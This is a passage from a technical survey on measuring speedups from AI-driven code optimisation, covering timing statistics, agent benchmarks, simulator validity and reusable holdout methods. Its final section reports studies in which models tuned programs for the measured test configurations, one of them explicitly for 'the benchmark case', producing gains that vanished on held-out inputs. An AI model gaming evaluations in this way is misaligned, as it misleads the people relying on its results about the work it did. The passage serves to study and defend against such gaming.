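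The median describes a typical run and is a sensible default for comparing finalists. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) divides the baseline's median time by the candidate's, and counts the speedup as exactly 1 unless a statistical test supports the difference. But the median ignores rare stalls, so a program that hangs for a second in 5% of its runs can still have an excellent median. The mean is more suitable for an owner who pays for total processor time, and a high percentile, such as the 99th, for one who has promised fast responses.

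### How picking the best creates a false gain

Suppose N candidates all run exactly as fast as the baseline. Each measured gain Xᵢ is then pure noise, which we can treat as normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The search reports the largest of them, M. For any t > 0,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tX₁)] + … + E[e^(tX_N)] = N·e^(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the largest of N positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

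E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

With noise of 2%, the figures are:

| Candidates | Expected false gain | Upper limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 6,000 | 7.4% | 8.3% |

Real candidates do differ in speed. If their true gains also follow a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation τ, the winner's expected true gain is only a fraction of its measured gain:

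true gain = measured gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 1% and σ = 2%, the fraction is a fifth. The winner of 1,000 candidates would measure about 7.2% faster than the baseline but would really be about 1.4% faster. The truly fastest candidate in the set would be about 3.2% faster than the baseline, and the search would probably not have selected it.

Fresh measurements of the winner remove this bias, because the new noise did not affect its selection. On average they show its true gain, which is zero in the first example and 1.4% in the second. Re-timing the top 50 instead of just the winner also gives the search a better chance of finding the candidate that is 3.2% faster. Choosing again among finalists brings back a little of the bias, about 0.4% with ten equally fast finalists and 63 runs of each, so the published figure should come from a third set of runs.

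Repeating the search doesn't reveal the error, because the winner of a second search over 1,000 equally fast candidates is also a lucky one, again with an apparent speedup of about 6.5%. The largest of 1,000 noisy values varies by only about 0.7 percentage points from one search to the next, so the two results would agree closely enough to look like a successful replication.

Testing each candidate for significance doesn't solve the problem either. Budanaz and colleagues use a 10% significance threshold, which is reasonable for grading one final answer per task. But if 1,000 candidates were no faster than the baseline, about 100 of them would still pass as faster by chance.

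A lucky score also biases the choice of parents, just as an inflated score from an exploit does. Periodically re-timing the best candidates and updating their stored scores reduces this bias.

Re-timing only removes noise that changes from run to run. If a candidate won because of its memory layout, the same executable will still have that advantage when it is timed again. The evaluator should therefore time several builds of each finalist, for example with the object files linked in a different order.

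### How many runs a small gain needs

Let δ be the smallest gain worth detecting and σ the noise of a single run. The number of runs needed for each program is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

where z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the gain if it is real. For a 1% gain with 2% noise,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/1)² ≈ 63

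With 63 runs of each program, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 percentage points on either side of the measured gain. Detecting a 2% gain takes 16 runs of each program, and detecting a 0.5% gain takes about 250.

If each run takes ten seconds, a comparison with 63 runs of each program takes 21 minutes, and doing this for 1,000 candidates would take 350 hours. The full comparison therefore belongs in the last stage of an evaluation cascade, with only a few runs per candidate before that. Testing ten finalists at once requires a stricter threshold of 0.5% each, which raises the number of runs to 107. Interleaving the baseline and candidate runs can halve that number if the timings in each pair have a correlation of 0.5.

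These runs have to be independent. Sixty-three passes through a loop in one process share the same memory layout and other chance conditions, so they provide far less evidence than 63 runs in separate processes.

When a team compares two versions of its search, such as two prompts, results also vary between runs of the same version. Budanaz and colleagues ran the same agent 20 times on the same program and got speedups from 0.51× to 100×. They calculate that a team making one attempt at each of 40 programs can detect a difference between versions only if it is about 1.3–2.0× or larger.

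### Baselines that manufacture gains

A speedup is a ratio, so a slow baseline raises it as much as a fast candidate does. If the baseline runs in debug mode at half its proper speed, a candidate built normally shows a 2× speedup even if its code is no faster. The speedup is also inflated when the baseline uses one thread and the candidate eight, when a baseline database keeps its default settings, or when a GPU baseline has a faster arithmetic mode such as TF32 switched off.

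Even a fair baseline can do well on one machine and badly on another. Budanaz and colleagues re-tested the same AI-written C programs on a second machine with 72 processor cores, and the average speedup rose by a factor of 1.61. They explain that the programs used the extra cores better than the baseline, which was compiled with Numba, a compiler for Python.

The baseline should run with its production settings, after any tuning that a competent engineer would try first, such as changing compiler options or the number of threads. The evaluator should build it the same way as the candidates and time it again in every comparison. If the evaluator reused a time from the first day of the search, any later change in the machine could be mistaken for a gain or loss in a candidate's performance. Running the baseline against itself can't detect a bad setting that slows both copies equally, so someone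 still has to compare the configuration with the one in production.

### Memory, energy and tail latency

A candidate can often gain speed by using more memory, so memory needs its own measurement. Sarıkayak and colleagues measure it in a separate run because tracking every allocation slows the program down. They record both the peak and a time-weighted average:

average memory = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ max(0, m(t) − m₀) dt

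where m(t) is memory use at time t, m₀ is the level at the start and T is the running time. The peak determines whether the program fits on a server. The average matters more when many programs share one.

Running time is an unreliable measure of energy use. Suppose a program draws 20 watts for ten seconds and so uses 200 joules. A parallel version that draws 60 watts for four seconds is 2.5 times as fast but uses 240 joules.

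Estimating tail latency takes many more measurements than estimating a median. With 100 requests, an estimate of the 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two, while with 10,000 requests, about 100 are above it. The program that sends the test requests should keep to a fixed schedule. If it waits for each reply before sending the next request, it records a one-second freeze as one slow request, even though real users might have sent a hundred in that second. *Taming Performance Variability caused by Client-Side Hardware Configuration* (2024) reports that the configuration of the machine sending the requests can also affect the result, and that even survey papers on performance variability ignore it.

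A candidate can also meet a limit on one of these quantities by luck. If the limit is 200 milliseconds and measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, a candidate with a true latency of 205 milliseconds passes 31% of the time. Some candidates like this will pass in a long search, so the finalists need fresh measurements of speed and every constrained quantity.

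### How benchmarks of coding agents verify speedups

Several benchmarks ask AI agents to speed up real software repositories and compare the results with changes that human experts made.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Condition for including a task | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Expert's change gives at least 1.2× on the chosen tests (1.1× for some) | Matches the expert on 41.2% of tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) |
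| SWE-Perf | 140 | Gain above 5% survives a statistical test | 2.26% average gain, against 10.85% for experts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Gain exceeds twice the standard deviation | 0.225 of the expert speedup (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| SWE-Opt | 102 | Manual check that the task is stable and reproducible | Detectable speedup on 17.6% of tasks, against 93.1% for experts (Gemini 3.1 Flash) |

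The GSO figure dates from April 2026 and the SWE-Perf figure from 2025, so neither includes the newest models.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counts a change as a success if it is correct and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. It combines the speedups on a task's tests with a harmonic mean because a geometric mean is easy to game. A program with speedups of 0.1× on one test and 1,000× on another has a geometric mean of 10× but a harmonic mean of 0.2×. No model succeeded on 5% of tasks in the original paper, and GSO later reported that Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%.

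He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Perf*, run three tests as a warm-up, time each test 20 times and remove outliers. They then reduce the original program's times by 1%, 2% and so on. The gain they record is the largest reduction at which the new version is still significantly faster. In SWE-Opt, a change in speed counts only if it is at least twice the estimated noise. Most of the correct patches that models wrote in a single attempt showed no such change.

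Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-timed the experts' changes for the first three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine, three times on each:

| Benchmark | Faster than the original in all 12 replays | Also meets the benchmark's own rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 91 of 102 | 39 of 102 |
| SWE-Perf | 48 of 140 | 11 of 140 |
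| SWE-fficiency | 470 of 498 | 411 of 498 |

The last column is a strict standard, because a task with a 95% chance of passing each replay has only a 54% chance of passing all twelve. SWE-Perf does badly on both measures. Its typical expert change reduced running time by 0.03% on replay, while timings varied by 1.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on ordinary unit tests, which do little to exercise the faster code. Selection probably contributed too. SWE-Perf drew its tasks from about 100,000 proposed changes and kept those with large measured gains, so some of the gains were likely to shrink when measured again.

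SWE-fficiency's headline result needs careful reading. Its score is a harmonic mean over all 498 tasks of the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, with a minimum of 0.001 per task. On at least one task the expert's speedup was around 249,000×. An agent that left that task alone and equalled the expert on the other 497 would score

498 / (497 + 1/0.001) = 0.33

Chen and colleagues examined eight agents and found that the worst ten tasks carried 58.5–82.8% of the weight in each agent's score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.155, although it was slightly faster than the expert on the median task. When they raised the minimum to 0.5, its score rose to 0.95 and it moved from third place to first.

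Across GSO and SWE-fficiency, at least one of ten public submissions equalled or beat the expert on 384 of the 450 tasks that passed every replay. Timing noise of a few per cent can explain little of that result, even though picking the best of ten favours lucky timings, because the expert changes in these benchmarks typically cut running time by more than half.

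## Choosing workloads and simulators that represent production

Careful timing measures how fast a program runs on one workload. Whether a speedup carries over to real use depends on how closely that workload resembles production. Many searches also replace the real system with a simulator, which must behave like the system it replaces.

### The case for optimism

Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley call this use of optimisation loops AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS), and they think performance problems suit it unusually well. They give three reasons besides the ease of measuring a speedup. Changes made for speed rarely alter what the system is meant to do, so a simple check is often enough, such as whether a load balancer still assigns every task. The code is usually short enough for a person to read. And simulators make it practical to try thousands of candidates.

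One case study concerns spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost 60–90% less than normal ones but that the provider can take back at any moment. A job with a deadline needs a policy for when to wait for a spot instance and when to pay full price. A five-hour search costing under $30 found a policy that saved 6% more on average than the best published one, and up to 35% more on individual traces (records of when spot instances were available).

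Another example concerns language models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, which each handle part of the text. Popular experts overload their processors, so the serving system has to copy them and spread the copies across processors. An open-source program took 693 milliseconds to work out a new arrangement, and an unpublished one from a leading AI lab took 19.5 milliseconds. The search found a program that balanced the load equally well in 1.51 milliseconds.

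Both results come from simulators. The simulator for experts has 168 lines of code and takes its load from a dataset of chatbot conversations and another of school maths problems. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise using a broad set of tests that includes edge cases. When they scored spot-instance policies on a single availability pattern, the top-scoring policies did worse on other patterns. Using more varied traces reduced the problem.

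The amount of feedback also affected the savings. The search cut costs by 7.7% when the model was given only the total cost, and by 13.0% when it was given details of the five worst cases. With a full breakdown of every trace, the reduction fell to 10.2%, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

Google's data centres provide better evidence, because there the winning program went into production. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free, those processors are stranded. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the function that ranks the machines able to take a job, and scored candidates in a simulator that used historical snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity. Let c and m be the shares of a machine's free processors and free memory that the job would take. The winning function was

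score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c = m, so the function favours machines where the job would use the same fraction of the free cores and the free memory. For a job that needs 4 cores and 8 GB of memory, a machine with 16 cores and 32 GB free scores −2.5, and one with 8 cores and 80 GB free scores −5.8. The job therefore goes to the first machine. Placing it on the second would have left 72 GB of memory but only 4 cores free.

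Google tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then deployed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after deployment showed it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Novikov and colleagues write that these measurements confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't publish the simulator's prediction, so outsiders can't tell how accurate it was.

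This was also a favourable case. The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so it can't make an invalid assignment, and Google had records of its entire fleet to use in simulations.

### Searching for workloads where the winner loses

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, looked for weaknesses in programs that had already won. They ran three optimisation systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) with two models each on five tasks, and took the top scorer every time, which gave them 30 programs. Their tool, also called AICHILLES, searches for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the original:

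1. It reads the evaluator's code and lists the settings that define a workload, such as the number of GPUs. An LLM works out which combinations are valid. If the original program fails on a generated workload, the tool revises the rules.
2. Four LLM agents alter the workloads. Each looks for one kind of weakness, because a single agent that had found a crash tended to keep producing similar crashes.
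3. The tool runs the evolved program and counts how often each line executes. It skips workloads that repeat behaviour it has already seen, and runs the original program on the rest for comparison.
4. It groups the failures by the function that dominates the run, and counts each group as one weakness.

It found 49 weaknesses:

| Type | What the evolved program does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Runs much longer than the original | 25 |
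| Memory | Uses much more memory | 11 |
| Correctness | Crashes or returns an invalid result | 7 |
| Quality | Returns a valid but worse solution | 6 |

One of the crashes occurred in the expert-balancing task. The original program places one copy of an expert at a time. An evolved version fills up to 20 places at once from a list of the most heavily loaded experts. If the model has only 8 experts, the list has 8 entries, and the evolved version crashes when it reads past the end.

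Random testing, mutation-based fuzzing, property-based testing and a single LLM agent found fewer weaknesses in the same six hours, and none found a quality weakness. Quality weaknesses often depend on a particular combination of settings, so changing one setting at a time doesn't reveal them.

Zhou and colleagues explain the problem using Prism, a system that decides which GPU should host each of many language models. The original rule is 45 lines long. It goes through the models once and puts each on the GPU under the least pressure, meaning the fewest requests relative to its free memory. With M models and G GPUs, the number of steps grows in proportion to M × G, written O(MG).

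Engram's version scored higher on the benchmark but has 456 lines. It tries several orders and several placement rules. After each attempt, it runs up to 25 rounds of trial swaps between pairs of GPUs and recomputes the pressure for many of these swaps.

OpenEvolve's version has only 66 lines, but for every GPU it considers, it scans all the others to find the highest pressure among them, which raises the running time to O(MG²). With 100 models and 10 GPUs, the number of steps rises from about 1,000 to 10,000, which few people would notice. With 100 models and 1,000 GPUs, it rises from 100,000 to 100 million. A cluster has to recompute its placement whenever demand shifts, so a slow program leaves it running on an outdated placement.

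The extra scan is unnecessary, because the program could record the two highest pressures once per model and look up the answer from there, but a small benchmark doesn't reward that improvement. Doubling the number of GPUs while keeping the number of models the same would have exposed the problem. The original program should then take about twice as long, while OpenEvolve's would take about four times as long.

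Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent such weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. Warning the model about them in the prompt was not enough, and every task still had at least one. Next they put AICHILLES inside the loop. Each candidate faced 100 rounds of the search. If these exposed a weakness, the candidate scored −100 and the model received the workload as feedback. The final programs had no weaknesses that AICHILLES could find, but most of the gains shrank:

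| Task | Original | Evolved | Evolved with AICHILLES in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement (Prism) | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Reordering tables for LLM queries | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Expert balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Transfers between clouds (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

The gain on model placement fell from about 20% to nothing, and the gain on transaction scheduling from about 50% to 3.9%. Expert balancing improved, so robustness doesn't always reduce performance.

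Some of the lost gains may have been real. The tool rejects any scheduler that exceeds a limit on running time, even one whose savings outweigh the extra running time. The clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tool guided the search and judged the outcome. Another tool might find weaknesses that this one misses.

### Sampling real use

A workload that AICHILLES finds is valid, but it may never occur in practice. To learn how often each kind of case occurs, a team needs records of real use. A simple random sample of them can mislead, as this invented breakdown of the online shop's queries shows:

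| Query | Share of queries | Time now | Share of processor time | Time with the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short search | 95% | 10 ms | 39% | 8 ms |
| Long search | 4.9% | 100 ms | 20% | 90 ms |
| Catalogue export | 0.1% | 10 s | 41% | 12 s |

A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no exports. The candidate seems to cut processor time by about 17% on such a sample, but the saving is 1.6% when exports are included at their true frequency.

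The remedy is to sample each type separately, say 300 queries of each, and weight the average times by how often each type occurs:

average time = Σ (share of queries of type k × mean time for type k)

To choose its test cases, the GPU kernel benchmark *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran real models on real requests and recorded 12.4 million kernel calls. Merging identical calls left 87,700 distinct cases, of which the benchmark kept 582. For each operation, it kept the smallest, median and largest case, then added the most frequent ones, up to a total of five. This covers rare heavy cases that a random sample would probably miss.

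Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Atrex-Bench in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, drawing on 1,303 profiles from Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 processors. They kept the dimensions that a model's design fixes and sorted the varying ones, such as text length, into ranges. This left 30 operations with 440 input sizes. Each operation's weight is its share of GPU time, adjusted for how much of the fleet each application occupies. The top five operations account for about 64% of the total weight. One normalisation step has 56 of the 440 sizes but only 2.5% of the weight, so a plain average over sizes would have given it five times that weight.

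Recording only the sizes of inputs saves space and protects customers' data, but some programs behave differently depending on the contents. The shop's faulty top-k function lost good kettles only because similar products were next to each other in the catalogue. Oliaro and colleagues mostly generate values to fit the recorded sizes, but they replay inputs captured from real runs for operations whose behaviour depends on the data.

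Some cases matter even though they have almost no weight in an average, such as the largest order the shop has ever received or a catalogue twice its present size. These work better as constraints. The team can decide how far it expects the business to grow, search for bad workloads within that range, and require every finalist to stay within set time and memory limits on those workloads.

Production workloads change over time. A trace from January to March, for example, contains no Christmas rush. The team can include traces from the busiest days of the past year and test the final candidates on more recent weeks than those used in the search, much as Google tested its scheduling function. Yang and colleagues plan to refresh their benchmark from new traces and recompute the weights, while keeping old versions so that results remain comparable. The baseline also changes: in the four months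 before Oliaro and colleagues fixed their reference versions, the production software's speed drifted by 1–9% for the typical model.

A trace also reflects the program that was running when someone recorded it. If customers give up waiting after two seconds, a trace recorded with a slow program contains few follow-up searches, and replaying it understates the load that a faster program would receive.

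### Checking that a simulator ranks programs correctly

Running each candidate on the real system is often too slow. In *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026) report that a new caching policy for the PostgreSQL database takes 3 minutes to compile, 30 to load the data and 30 to run the benchmark, so testing hundreds of candidates would take weeks. They built a simulator with the help of an LLM and refined it during the search, adding overheads such as disk access and waiting for locks. They found it essential to calibrate the simulator against several existing policies instead of one. The resulting policy found data in the cache 19.8% more often than the best existing one.

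*Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) adds that a simulator used for scoring must give identical predictions for identical inputs, so that only a change in the candidate can change the score.

For choosing between programs, the simulator's absolute accuracy matters less than its ranking. Suppose programs a and b really take times r_a and r_b, and the simulator's errors are e_a and e_b. The difference it predicts is

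(r_a − r_b) + (e_a − e_b)

An error common to both programs cancels out. The ranking reverses when the errors differ by more than the real times do, in the opposite direction. Take two simulators of the shop's search service, with average query times in milliseconds:

| Program | Real system | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 100 | 70 | 99 |
| Version 1 | 92 | 63 | 95 |
| Version 2 | 88 | 60 | 84 |
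| Version 3 | 85 | 57 | 90 |
| Version 4 | 80 | 52 | 86 |

Simulator A's estimates are off by almost 29 milliseconds on average but rank all five programs correctly. Simulator B's estimates are off by less than 4 milliseconds but rank version 2 first, so the shop gains 12 milliseconds instead of 20.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings by comparing every pair of programs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

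τ is 1 for simulator A. Simulator B orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, so its τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. With only five programs this is weak evidence, since a random order does at least as well 12% of the time. With 20 programs, a random order would reach 0.6 less than once in a thousand tries. It also helps to record how much real performance the shop would lose by choosing the program the simulator ranks first, here 8 milliseconds, because τ can be high even when that program isn't the fastest.

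A simulator built from records of the old program may fit that program well and new ones badly. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) compared simulated results for one policy with real outcomes. The match was closer for products that had operated under that policy than for those that had operated under a different one, though the difference between the policies explains part of the gap. The programs used to test the simulator should therefore include candidates from the search itself, preferably ones built on different ideas. The team should repeat the test whenever the search finds a new kind of program.

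*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a simulator can reproduce average traffic but fail on rare bursts, and recommends comparing whole distributions and the slowest 5% of requests.

Selection makes simulator errors worse, as it does with timing noise, because the top scorer tends to be a candidate whose performance the simulator overestimates. Fresh timings remove the noise, but rerunning the same simulator reproduces the error, so the finalists have to run on the real system.

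*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can spot when a simulator's flaw matters. Real simulators have many known gaps. For example, the simple network model in ASTRA-sim 2.0 ignores congestion, which would favour candidates that send more data. Hwang and colleagues introduced flaws of this sort into a simulator of LLM serving and built 29 pairs of problems. The problems in each pair had the same candidates, flaw and simulator recommendation but different workloads, and the recommendation was right for only one of them.

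A model that always followed the simulator would score 50%. Of the 13 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as well as they had with the unaltered simulator, where they were nearly perfect. Most of the others stayed nearer to 50%, with GPT-6 Sol at 66% and Grok 4.7 at 67%. Many models identified the flaw and still chose the wrong design. The best models could therefore help review a simulator, but the study took its "right" answers from another simulator, so it doesn't replace a comparison with the real system.

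### GPU kernels under production conditions

A test of one component in isolation is also a kind of simulator, and it can mislead about the gain to the whole system. Novikov and colleagues collected input sizes from users of a matrix-multiplication kernel at Google and gave half of those sizes to AlphaEvolve. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut the Gemini model's training time by 1%. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time.

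Atrex-Bench scores a kernel against a hardware ceiling, the fastest it could run given the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Yang and colleagues tested six models, all since superseded. When every operation counted equally, the median result was 12.9% of the ceiling for GPT-5.5 and 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. When operations were weighted by production time, the scores were 10.7% and 5.9%. Opus did well on operations limited by memory speed and badly on those limited by arithmetic, which include the heaviest ones in production. None of the six models beat Alibaba's production kernels on the median operation, though Opus came close at 0.99× their speed. Yang and colleagues also built an agent with a library of optimisation knowledge, which beat the production kernels on two attention operations.

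Oliaro and colleagues took kernels that five AI agents had spent a total of 6,900 hours writing and put them back into the 11 complete models they came from. Only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the software that compiles the whole model, or crashes on input sizes that the isolated tests had never produced.

After removing the kernels that broke a model, they measured what was left. These are the results for kernels that the agents wrote independently of each other:

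| Agent | Speedup of isolated layers | Speedup of whole models | Models that still worked | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48× | 1.15× | 7 of 11 | 0.42 |
| Claude Code | 4.74× | 1.09× | 6 of 11 | 0.35 |
| KDA | 3.05× | 1.13× | 11 of 11 | 1.11 |
| Codex | 2.92× | 0.96× | 5 of 11 | 0.11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97× | 0.98× | 9 of 11 | 0.63 |

The overall score multiplies speedup, correctness and the share of model families that still work. An agent that changed nothing would score about 1.0, so only KDA did better than leaving the production kernels unchanged.

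The isolated speedups and the overall scores put only five of the ten pairs of agents in the same order, so τ is zero. The isolated and whole-model speedups put eight pairs in the same order, for a τ of 0.6, though each agent's whole-model speedup covers only the models that still worked with its kernels. The isolated test therefore gave a rough idea of which agents' kernels were faster, but almost no idea of which agents' kernels would work.

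Kernels also interfered with each other. Of the 71 layer kernels that were correct and at least as fast as production in isolation, 26 gave wrong results once the same agent's lower-level kernels ran beneath them. When Oliaro and colleagues had the agents write each layer on top of the finished lower-level kernels, the number of correct, faster layers rose from 45 to 80. A team that plans to release several optimised components together should therefore test them together, and ideally run each search on top of the components it has already accepted.

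## Keeping held-out checks valid during a long search

A held-out check stays valid only as long as nobody acts on its results. Suppose the online shop sets aside 300 recorded queries and runs them on the winner of each search. The first winner fails some of them, so an engineer rewrites the prompt and starts again. The same happens with every winner until the thirtieth, which passes partly because the team kept searching until one did. The results on those queries have guided the team's work for weeks, even though no model has read the queries.

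Statisticians call this adaptive reuse: each new test on a set of data depends on the results of earlier tests on the same data.

### How one bit per round gives the answers away

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions that needs very little feedback. Entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels, and a leaderboard shows the share each entry got right. The attacker submits random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. For the final entry, the attacker takes a majority vote of the kept guesses on each label.

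Each kept guess agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. With n labels and k guesses, the measured score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 4,000 labels, the number in Blum and Hardt's simulation, 1,000 guesses should raise the score to about 61%. The entry still scores 50% on any other labels. The attacker needed to learn only whether each guess beat 50%.

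People can do the same thing by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a careful analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones. Every record had 10,000 random measurements and a coin-flip label, so no rule could truly beat 50% accuracy. The analyst found measurements that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those that also did so in the held-out data, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out score was misleading because the analyst had already used that data to choose the measurements.

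The damage depends on how much the search has been told. After k yes-or-no answers there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so the next program is one of at most 2ᵏ that someone could in principle have listed before drawing the tests. Dwork and colleagues prove that this multiplies the risk of being misled by at most 2ᵏ. Applied to the shop's 300 random queries, with 95% confidence, it gives:

| Earlier answers from the same 300 queries | Possible histories | Failure rate a clean pass can rule out |
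|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | above 1.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | above 3.3% |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | above 21% |
| 100, at most three of them "yes" | 166,751 | above 4.9% |

These figures assume that the search receives no information about the queries beyond the answers. The last row suggests that asking many questions is safe if nearly every answer is "no", because each "no" is predictable and so reveals very little.

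### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm uses this idea to make a holdout set reusable. For each candidate, it compares the average score on the search's own data with the average on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, it returns the score on the search data, which the search already had. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

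Thresholdout guarantees that, with probability 1 − β, every answer lies within τ of the candidate's true average until the budget runs out. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number n of held-out cases, provided the number of candidates caught overfitting grows more slowly than n². In the coin-flip experiment, using Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set. The analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the measurements carried information about the label.

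However, the constants in the proof require about 17 million held-out cases for 1,000 candidates, a budget of ten, scores between 0 and 1, τ = 0.1 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and write that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

The Ladder is simpler and fits optimisation better. It stores the best score so far. If a new candidate beats that score by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the published score can improve only about 1/η times, so most answers reveal almost nothing about the held-out data.

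However the search chooses its candidates, the published best score stays close to the true best, with an error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for k candidates and n cases. Publishing every score in full allows an error of order √(k/n), which grows far faster with k. With steps of 0.05, the proof shows that about 50,000 cases keep the error within 0.1 for 1,000 candidates. That covers only the best score, and the other candidates get no estimate at all, but an optimisation loop mostly needs the best one.

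Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new candidate and the best one. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition through the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

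Running several searches at once weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A team with five parallel searches should therefore score them all through one Ladder, or collect about five times as many cases.

Recent methods for AI agents reveal even less about held-out results. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) replaces the published score with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", and caps both the number of questions and the number of improvements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) returns only decisions and divides the allowed error among all possible decision histories. It also notes that benchmarks often survive reuse better than worst-case theory predicts, as the photo-quality competition did.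 But entrants in that competition submitted only lists of labels, whereas a candidate in code optimisation is a program that can check which case it is running on.

### Sixteen gains that did not transfer

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied that situation with 22 small programs for Apple graphics processors, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. The search was very simple. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, it asked a model to revise the current program and replaced that program with the revision if the revision scored higher. The three models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all since superseded.

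The evaluator ran each candidate on three configurations (combinations of input size and other settings). The score was the geometric mean of the three speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's limit, or zero if any output was wrong. After every round, the model received the speed and correctness results for each configuration. The evaluator held out a fourth configuration during the search and used it only once, to test the final program. The instructions called for code that works with whatever settings it receives, and no prompt encouraged exploits.

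Of 65 completed searches, 53 produced a gain of at least 5%. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain failed to transfer, meaning the final program was wrong on the held-out configuration or less than 5% faster than the starting program. If we treat the 53 searches as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this failure rate is about 20% to 44%.

| What went wrong | Failures | Example | Measured gain | Held-out gain |
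|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only for the measured case | 9 | Opus, sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong code on an unmeasured branch | 2 | Gemini, lookup argument | 36.5× | wrong output |
| Strategy fitted to the test data | 3 | Gemini, bucket sums | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign: no room for a gain | 2 | Opus, 3D wave equation | 1.26× | 1.00× |
| Held-out case written into the code | 0 (four passed) | Gemini, Keccak hash | 10.4× | 15.7× |

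A model can tune one branch of a program for the measured configurations and leave a slow branch for the rest. Sumcheck is a step in a cryptographic proof that multiplies d tables of numbers together. Every measured configuration had d = 2. Opus wrote a hand-tuned routine for d = 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and a generic one for every other value. The held-out configuration had d = 3, so it used the generic routine and ran slower than the original program. Similarly, GPT-5.5 wrote a Fourier transform with a fallback for unmeasured sizes whose work grows with the square of the size, and the program ran at 0.23× the original's speed on the held-out size.

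One of the nine contained no new branch. Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a small table in each thread. The measured mode uses that routine three times per thread and ran at 2.10×. The held-out mode uses it 15 times, so the threads ran out of registers (the processor's fastest storage) and the speed fell to 0.34×.

All nine of these programs gave correct output on the held-out configuration, but eight ran slower than the program they were meant to improve. A held-out check that tested only correctness would have passed all nine.

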